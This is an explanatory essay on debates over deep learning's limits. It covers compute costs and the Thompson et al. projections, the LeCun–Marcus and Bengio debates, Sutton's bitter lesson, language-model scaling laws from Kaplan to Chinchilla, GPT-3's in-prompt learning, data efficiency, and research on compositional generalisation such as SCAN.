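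Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the trend also made past progress look less impressive. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat rapidly rising research costs as a reason for pessimism. Garfinkel accepted that AI might be different, but he wanted someone to explain why.

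His inference is sound, but it concerns progress per unit of compute, and investors care about what the progress is worth. A translation system slightly too poor to use earns nothing, but a modest reduction in its errors might make it a product, and the graph did not show such thresholds.

Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, thought the limit was close. In July 2019 he said that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He still expected more compute to bring gains, but more slowly, because nobody could keep up with tenfold growth every year. That December he told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, that the top experiments cost seven figures. He ruled out nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that". He also said that the field would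 hit a wall at some point, and "in many ways we already have". Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had predicted an AI winter a year earlier, cited the remark as support in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*.

### The ninth power

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2020) gave the most detailed version of the cost argument. It collected 1,058 papers and compared the reported performance of systems with the computing they needed.

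They began with a rough theoretical minimum. Deep networks work well when they have more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples, n. Training cost is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least as n². Statistical theory says that error falls at best as 1/√n, which means that halving it takes four times as many examples. Four times the examples and four times the weights make sixteen times the compute:

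compute ∝ (1 / error)^4

The published systems did much worse than this. For image classification on ImageNet, the best-fitting exponent was 9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would then take 2^9, or 512, times the compute, with a range from 128 to about 15,000 times across the interval.

The 9 refers to the operations a network needs to process one picture. Thompson and colleagues also estimated the total work of the training hardware, which gave a different set of exponents:

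| Task and measure | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| ImageNet, operations per picture | 9 | 512 times |
| ImageNet, training hardware | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
| Question answering, training hardware | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Object detection, name recognition and translation, training hardware | about 50 | about 10^15 times |

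An exponent of 50 mostly reflects scores that barely improved while computing use rose greatly. The ImageNet figures are more informative, and they agree with what Piekniewski noticed. If compute rises with the ninth power of the factor by which error falls, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the error by only slightly more than half.

In Thompson and colleagues' data, the best ImageNet system had an error rate of 11.5 per cent, counting only its first guess. They projected that reaching 5 per cent would take about 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion. They evidently used the exponent of 14, since an exponent of 9 gives a factor of only 1,800. They didn't expect anyone to pay that much. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable, so researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or move to other methods.

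The projection was much less certain than the observation that progress had been expensive. An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well as the power law, and it put the cost of reaching 5 per cent at 10^19 dollars, a hundred million times the power law's estimate. Compute also explained only 43 per cent of the variation in ImageNet scores, and the systems differed in design as well as in size. Estimating the return on compute properly requires varying the amount while keeping the method fixed, as the work on language-model scaling laws did.

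The pessimism was fairly accurate for ImageNet itself. Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9 per cent in 2022, still far from 5 per cent, although mislabelled pictures make the last few percentage points hard to interpret. But researchers and investors had mostly moved on to tasks where scores were still rising quickly and the results were worth more money.

### What the computing cost in the end

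Compute kept growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in all. At that rate, the 512-fold increase that sounded prohibitive takes less than four years. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 3,000-fold increase in eight years. The earlier trend of tenfold growth a year would have multiplied the figure tens of millions of times.

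Carey and Pesenti were therefore right that tenfold growth could not last. Pesenti was also right that costs would rise steeply, and Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. But Pesenti underestimated what companies would pay. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum.

Efficiency made up much of the difference. The performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, which, with the 3.5-fold growth in spending, is enough to account for the fivefold growth in compute. Algorithms improved as well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. OpenAI reported even faster gains in translation and game-playing. The Transformer, a new design,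 beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, and a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it with an eighth of the compute.

Thompson and colleagues knew of the work on AlexNet, and their own data suggested that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. They doubted that better algorithms would help as much at the frontier, because reaching an old result with less compute is not the same as achieving a new one. The Transformer did both, since it needed less compute than earlier models and became the basis of the large language models. Thompson and colleagues had called for this kind of improvement, so its success supports their advice even though it undermines their projections.

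The premise that nobody would pay for more computing failed most clearly. Investment grew, which is the opposite of what happens in an AI winter. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. These totals are not the cost of training, because most of the money is for data centres and equipment that last for years and also serve customers, and some has nothing to do with AI.

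But investors are nervous. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked a sharp fall in technology shares that October to fears about the spending, which could reach $828 billion for five companies.

The present rate of growth has limits too. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Companies could use more chips instead, and the leading laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's supply. Once they have done that, Epoch AI argues, chips and data centres would have to be built even faster to keep up the pace. That would require dramatic changes in the economy, because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

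## What did defenders reply, and what did the scaling experiments show?

Defenders of deep learning rarely denied that it had limits. They mostly disagreed with critics about the remedy, especially how much of it people would have to design by hand. Until 2020, neither side had much evidence about what far larger networks would do.

### LeCun against Marcus

LeCun and Marcus debated in public at New York University on 5 October 2017. The announcement, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, presented the question as one of nature and nurture. Advocates such as LeCun expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to matter most. Critics such as Marcus thought that AI would stay limited unless engineers built more into it. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the question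 as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. Marcus proposed ten things to build in, including representations of objects, sets and causes. According to Marcus, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

A learner can't work with all the built-in terms set to zero, because it needs some rule for going beyond its examples. LeCun's own work on convolution had built one in. The two men therefore disagreed about how much to build in, and LeCun, too, thought existing methods were not enough. *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, Vodrahalli's (2017) notes on a lecture LeCun gave that November, describes the machine-learning paradigm as "not complete".

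When Marcus published his ten concerns in January 2018, Dietterich replied in a series of tweets, which LeCun endorsed (Synced, 2018). Dietterich objected that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. A translation network, for example, stores a representation of the whole source sentence and generates the translation from it. He called deep learning a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out.

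The argument resumed in November 2018. In tweets that The Next Web collected, LeCun wrote that it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something". He claimed only that deep learning, which he defined as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be part of the solution. Marcus had been calling it one tool among many since 2012, so their stated positions were close. They still disagreed about whether the missing part would be another trained network or a system of explicit symbols.

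In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), Marcus argued for symbols on the grounds that deep learning had "no obvious way" of taking in basic facts, such as that dogs have noses, or of building on them. He concluded that anyone who wanted machines to learn by reading Wikipedia should consider starting with a design suited to the knowledge in it. This argument was more useful than most in the exchange because researchers could test it by training a network on Wikipedia and asking it questions.

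### Bengio's middle position

The quarrel had started when Marcus tweeted praise for an interview with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had said that he wanted to "build on" deep learning rather than forget it, so that it could reason, learn about causes and explore the world.

In a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Bengio borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step. He thought networks were already good at System 1 tasks. He wanted to extend them to System 2 by having them attend to a few high-level variables at a time and learn how those variables affect one another. The parts would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent.

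Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December. According to a viewer's summary in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus argued that it needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* called the conversation "remarkably civil" and reported that both men saw a need for collaboration. Marcus was still puzzled afterwards. In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, he recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based, while other defenders had no interest in imitating the brain.

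His puzzlement was reasonable, because Bengio's and LeCun's definitions of deep learning each cover almost any network anyone might invent, so few failures could count against deep learning.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the boldest case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that available computing power changes little over the few years of a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a longer period, he argued, computing becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

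In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs containing expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He advised researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, which were much like what Marcus wanted to add.

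All four of Sutton's cases are areas where a general method eventually won, so they cannot show how long the next success will take or which general method will achieve it.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the human work had only moved elsewhere. People still design the network, choose how to train it, and assemble and label the data. Convolution is also built-in human knowledge, and a network would need many times more computation to learn it from scratch. Brooks thought that image networks needed more such knowledge. One network misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person makes, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He added that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts,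 compared with 20 for a human brain.

A Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy tested the point about convolution in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, which used almost no convolution. When the team trained it only on the million or so pictures in ImageNet, it scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks. When they pretrained it on 300 million pictures, it matched or beat them. The results bore out both Brooks's claim that built-in knowledge saves a great deal of data and Sutton's claim that enough data can replace it. Brooks was also right about who could afford this approach, since a university department could not have paid to train the largest models that followed.

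### A bet that nobody made

A 2018 internet forum discussion shows how hard it was to turn these positions into predictions. One participant thought that networks trained by reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of environments might learn how to learn, and that scaling this up could be enough for human-level AI. The other replied that deep learning is a form of regression (fitting a curve to data) and that working out causes is a different problem, so a larger network would still be the wrong tool. The optimist pointed to programs that played the complicated video game Dota. The sceptic answered that those programs could run endless experiments in a toy world, and that reinforcement learning deserved the credit.

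They then tried to agree on a bet. The optimist thought human-level AI within 25 years was plausible but less likely than not, and wanted odds of 20 to 1 on it. The sceptic preferred a bet that could be settled in five years. The optimist offered even money that a two-legged robot would teach itself to run over rough ground, but the sceptic would not have found that surprising or counted it as progress towards general intelligence. They had little to bet on because they expected mostly the same things in the near term.

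Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford studied such disagreements more systematically. Cremer interviewed 25 experts, before GPT-3 appeared, and drew up a list of 40 limitations of deep learning that they had mentioned. She traced the disagreement to five open scientific questions:

- whether networks form abstract representations effectively
- whether the way they generalise is grounds for optimism
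- whether they can build compact causal models of the world, and whether they need to
- whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether a system has to act on a real environment in order to learn

The study was meant to make readers on both sides less certain. But some of the 40 limitations soon looked outdated. One was that networks could not build and parse sentences by grammatical rules well enough, but within three years chatbots were writing fluent prose for millions of people.

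### Measuring the effect of size

The power laws that Hestness and colleagues found for training data in 2017 were flattest for language, with an exponent of about −0.066 for predicting the next word.

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, extended this to network size and compute. The researchers mostly used Transformers, which calculate, for each position in a text, how much each earlier position should count, a step called attention. The models ranged from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of text they took in at once, and the number of examples per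 training step.

They measured the loss on text held back from training. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do on real text because what people write is not fully predictable.

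The loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, so long as the other two were not holding it back. For compute, with the model size chosen as well as possible for each budget, the law was

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after multiplying it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 0.076 | 0.95 of the original | 0.84 of the original |
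| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Halving the loss would therefore take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. But the loss is a logarithm, so small reductions matter more than they seem to. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 per cent. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 2.67 and raise the probability to about 7 per cent, and a thousand times the compute would raise it to about 12 per cent.

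Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. Larger models also reached any given loss with fewer training examples. When Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was slightly higher than on text like the training data, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. The larger models were therefore not just fitting the quirks of their training data, which came from pages popular on Reddit. This was a mild test of generalisation, since all the text was ordinary written English.

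Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend across the eight orders of magnitude of compute they could study. They had no theory to explain the trend, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating the power law as a universal theorem, because different conditions produce different slopes.

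### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It could write several coherent paragraphs at a time, and it could do a few tasks that nobody had trained it for, though mostly badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but nearly the same design. The training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The comparison between the two models is close to a controlled test of scale, though the text also became more varied.

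The loss stayed very near the predicted line for another two orders of magnitude of compute. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in its prompt. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 scored 4 per cent, while GPT-3 scored 14.6 per cent without examples and 29.9 per cent with them. People trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

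GPT-3 also provided evidence against Marcus's point about facts by showing that a network could learn them from text. Its training text included Wikipedia, and it got 64 per cent of the questions right on a trivia test without looking anything up. When given examples, it got 71 per cent, more than a system that was trained for such questions and could search 21 million documents. However, GPT-3 also stated falsehoods as fluently as facts.

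Scores on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, bear directly on claims of a plateau. Doubling the size of the best model had recently improved the score by only 1.5 points, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues took as a sign that making everything bigger was "not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times the size of the previous best model, raised the score from 68 to 76 per cent, or 86 with examples in the prompt. Part of the jump to 86 was not due to size, because the examples made clear that the answer had to be a single word.

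### Learning from the prompt

Earlier language models usually needed a second round of training for each new task, with thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. For example, a prompt might list words with punctuation marks inserted between their letters, each followed by the same word spelled normally, and end with a new word containing the marks for GPT-3 to spell normally.

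The model turns the prompt into tokens and passes them through 96 layers. In each layer, attention lets the last position draw on the earlier ones, so it can pick up both the letters of the new word and the relation between the two halves of each earlier line. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The weights don't change at any point, so the model doesn't retain what it learned from the prompt once the prompt is gone.

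Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to do this. Its training text was full of lists, tables and questions with answers, and a model predicts such text better if it can work out the pattern from the first few entries. The forum optimist had hoped that networks would learn how to learn through reinforcement learning, but GPT-3 acquired a version of this ability by learning to predict text.

On the punctuation task, GPT-3 was right 8 per cent of the time with instructions alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. Larger models gained more from each added example. But no model could spell words backwards, even with many examples. Brown and colleagues were also unsure how often GPT-3 was learning something new from a prompt. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, so examples of translation could only help it identify which skill to use. Artificial tasks such as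 the punctuation task are better evidence of new learning.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Arithmetic was a clear case. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and three-digit sums less than 10 per cent of the time. Little of this was memorised, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems appeared in the training text in the forms the researchers searched for.

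Some of the suddenness comes from scoring that gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of getting all three digits of an answer right rises from 13 to 51 to 86 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability came from this kind of scoring. That makes the jumps less mysterious, but a user who needs correct sums still sees the model become able to add.

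A smooth curve also does not guarantee that a model will gain every ability. GPT-3 did little better than chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence implied another, and it was unreliable about everyday physics. Brown and colleagues provided the strongest evidence for scale, but they did not expect scale to be enough. They expected pure text prediction to reach its limits because its objective treats every token as equally important and the model has no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning.

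### The recipe changes

Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much data. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

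In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They fitted a formula in which the shortage of weights and the shortage of data each add to the loss:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponents are close together, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times larger. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and scored 67.5 per cent on a broad exam-style test where Gopher had scored 60.

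The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used the same step-size schedule for every run. Researchers normally shrink the step size over the course of a run, on a schedule that matches its length. Without that match, the shorter runs gave worse results than they could have, which made training smaller models on more data seem less worthwhile.

The correction also removed a limit that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. Under their recipe, the data grew so slowly that their scaling laws would contradict each other at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. The contradiction no longer applied once the data grew as fast as the model. But the new recipe needed far more text, about 3.5 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size.

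### Are language models still hungry for data?

In his first concern, about data, Marcus argued that deep learning needed too many training examples and that it lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from "explicit, verbal definition". His example of such a definition was "schmister", a word he introduced for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21.

GPT-3 largely overcame the first problem. Brown and colleagues gave it definitions of invented words and asked it to use each in a sentence. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes." It produced a plausible sentence for all five words, and the researchers did not discard any attempts. This was a small test, and an easier one than Marcus's, which also requires inferring whether your parents still have a schmister. Current models routinely make that kind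 of inference, but they forget the word when the conversation ends unless something stores it for them, while a person may remember it for years.

The second claim still holds for training. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that an American child hears around 6 million words a year. At about 1.4 tokens per word, that child would need some 36,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. Later models used more, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or about four million years of listening. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which learn many languages and many facts that no child knows, and cannot see or touch what the words refer to. Even so, children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text used to train these models.

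Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. On the competition's tests of grammar and understanding, the first round's winners beat some models trained on far more text. Models can therefore learn much of grammar without an internet's worth of text. But the best entries trained on the same words many times, and in the second round the entries that used more compute generally did better, so extra computing partly made up for the missing data.

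In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied the same trade by asking how well a model could perform with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They estimated that they could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data by repeating the text, penalizing large weights much more strongly than usual and combining several models. That reduction would be valuable to a company running short of text, but it is small compared with the gap between models and children, since GPT-3 was trained on about 3,500 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

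## Could neural networks recombine what they had learned?

Networks may have needed so much data partly because they were bad at reusing what they had already learned. A person who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", and a person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Researchers use the term systematicity for this ability to combine known parts by known rules in new ways. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a mind built from symbols has it automatically, because it can swap the symbols for the dog and the cat. They argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that a network that can represent one sentence can also represent the other.

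Marcus's third concern, about hierarchical structure, relied on a new test of whether networks could recombine what they had learned. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni invented SCAN, a small command language, and trained recurrent networks to translate its commands into actions.

### What the networks had to work out

SCAN has 13 words, six actions (walk, look, run, jump, turn left and turn right) and 20,910 possible commands. One of the longer commands is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice". It translates into actions like this:

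1. "Jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, four times over, which makes eight actions.
2. "Twice" applies to that whole phrase, so there are now 16.
3. "Walk opposite right" means turning right two times and then walking, which makes three actions.
4. "Thrice" turns those three into nine.
5. "And" puts the nine after the 16, for a total of 25. The word "after" in its place would have reversed the order.

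The networks were trained only on commands paired with the correct actions, so they had to infer what each word does and which other words it applies to.

Lake and Baroni used the standard design for machine translation at the time, in which one recurrent network encodes the command as a list of numbers and another turns those numbers into actions, one after the other. They tried 180 versions, which differed in size, in the type of recurrent unit and in whether they used attention. The best version on each test scored as follows:

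| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on those needing up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks could recombine what they had learned to some extent. After training on about 840 commands, 4 per cent of the total, one network got 93 per cent of the rest right. But the failure with "jump" is striking, because the training data included "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and a tenth of it was "jump" by itself.

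The network's internal code for "run" was close to its codes for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 out of a maximum of 1, but the command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15. This suggests why what the network had learned about doing things twice did not carry over to jumping, much as Marcus's network could not copy a digit that had never varied. The network did better with "turn left" because it had seen that action in many combinations, including commands such as "walk left".

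Lake and Baroni concluded that networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. They suspected that this was partly why networks needed so much data, and ran a small translation experiment. They trained a network on English sentences and their French translations, including 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy". They then tested it on eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It got all eight right for "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

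Both failures on SCAN are weaker evidence than they look. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 per cent of the longer test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice". That phrase alone takes 24 actions, too many for the training set, so the pattern never occurred in training. The best network's score also rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent when the researchers forced it to produce the right number of actions. Lake and Baroni admitted that a network in the "jump" test might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, which every English speaker already knows. When they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, the network got 38 per cent of the others right, and with 32 combinations it got 88 per cent. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN did not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

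### New designs and larger models

Some researchers responded by changing the network's design. Convolutional networks recombined SCAN's words better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no pattern, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) took as a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that did substantially better than others on "jump" by processing word meanings separately from sentence structure. Later systems that combined networks with symbols did better still. These successes support Lake and Baroni's claim about standard networks, because researchers achieved them by building in some of the missing structure.

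At first, making models larger did little on its own to help them recombine what they had learned. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested Google's pretrained language models on turning sentences into formal queries and commands. After further training on each task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. For example, given a request for a meeting "with my team", a small model correctly looked up the team's members. A model with 11 billion weights instead titled the meeting "Team Meeting", because most of its training examples were plain calendar entries.

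When models learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did score better. But even a model with 540 billion weights, learning from the prompt, usually scored below a much smaller one trained on the task.

### Splitting the problem in the prompt

The same month, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) nearly solved SCAN's length test with a different kind of prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they used a version of GPT-3 without training it on SCAN. One prompt contained eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones, and another contained 14 examples of how to translate short commands.

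*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates these in order, and a program adds each answer to the prompt before the next translation, so each step is only slightly harder than the one before.

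With this method, the model got 99.7 per cent of the long commands right. With the same 14 translation examples but no splitting, it got 16.2 per cent, so the improvement cannot come from the model having seen SCAN on the internet. Its few mistakes were mostly small, such as tripling four repetitions and getting nine.

Zhou and colleagues showed that a large pretrained model can apply rules to much longer commands once someone has shown it the rules and a good procedure. They chose examples meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and also showed the model how to divide the work. Their result does not answer the original claim, because Lake and Baroni had asked whether a network would discover the rules from its training data. Model quality mattered too, since an earlier version of the same model scored only 60.7 per cent with the same method.

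### Practice at recombining

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that a network might learn to look for rules if it was trained on many problems with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They trained an ordinary Transformer with only 1.4 million weights on 100,000 problems, each with its own miniature language.

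In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. For each problem, the network received a set of examples and then had to interpret new phrases. The meanings changed between problems, so memorising them didn't help and the network had to work them out from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, as GPT-3's do when it learns from a prompt.

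Twenty-five people took the same test in a language that was new to them and got 80.7 per cent of the phrases right, while the network averaged 82.4 per cent. The scores are close partly because the researchers had added typical human errors to the training data, at about the rate people made them. More impressively, the best-trained copy made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

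The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" test, where a Transformer trained this way scored 99.8 per cent and the same Transformer with standard training scored 0.7 per cent. Only the training differed, so the 2017 failure was not inherent in neural networks. The result also shows that the original claim about standard training still held six years later, for a newer type of network. But on the length test, the network trained with this method got every answer wrong.

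The network's systematicity was also narrow. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) examined a version trained without the human errors, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the rules of the human test and generated 100 new phrases. The network interpreted 51 correctly no matter which words stood for which colours, but it always failed on 25. Its practice problems had included rules for repeating something two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat something nine times. When they trained a network without any rule for four repetitions, it could not reliably learn that rule either, even though it had practised with three and five.

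They did not test people on the new phrases, so nobody knows how much better people would do, but it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a colour eight times but not nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, and that doing well on a test does not provide one. This is a fair point about psychology, but it matters less for the question of what deep learning can do.

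### Does scale bring it about?

Some recent experiments suggest that larger networks and more data can be enough for recombination. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks on tasks that each combined a few components from a larger set. The networks learned to handle new combinations as their size and the number of training tasks increased, and the number of training tasks they needed rose more slowly than the number of possible combinations. This required training tasks that covered the space of possible tasks well enough. A network cannot learn a component that never appears, and it also has trouble if some components appear only with each other.

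*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training image networks on more kinds of combination helped them with new ones, but adding more pictures of the same combinations was not enough. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 27 to 95 per cent lower.

Other work casts doubt on some of the earlier successes. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers on sequences of simple operations, such as sorting a string of letters or picking out its most frequent letter. Different sequences often do the same thing. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same answer as picking the letter first and then sorting. A network can therefore succeed on a "new" sequence by recognising an overall effect it learned in training. Networks trained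 only on final answers scored about 70 per cent when the test sequences had equivalents in the training data, and less than 5 per cent when they did not.

Networks also trained on the intermediate results did far better, and were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length. But they too got worse when an operation appeared in a position where it had rarely been during training.

Large commercial models show a milder version of the same weakness. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked models for facts that take two steps to find, such as the year the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. They counted how often a model failed even though it could answer each step separately. For Meta's Llama 3 models, this share fell from 72 per cent with 1 billion weights to 39 per cent with 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 billion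 and 405 billion. It was 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. These models are now well behind the best, so the exact figures are out of date, but they suggest that working in steps helped more than the last increase in size.

SCAN is also an easy test in one respect, because the command states what to do. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave Transformers two grids of digits and asked for a series of moves that would turn one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can hide the effects of an earlier one. The largest network, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary test problems, but only 55.3 per cent of problems in which the moves interacted more and 15.8 per cent of the hardest group. When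 the researchers supplied all the moves except the last, as SCAN more or less does, the difference almost disappeared. Size helped, since the smallest network solved only 16 per cent of the problems with more interaction.

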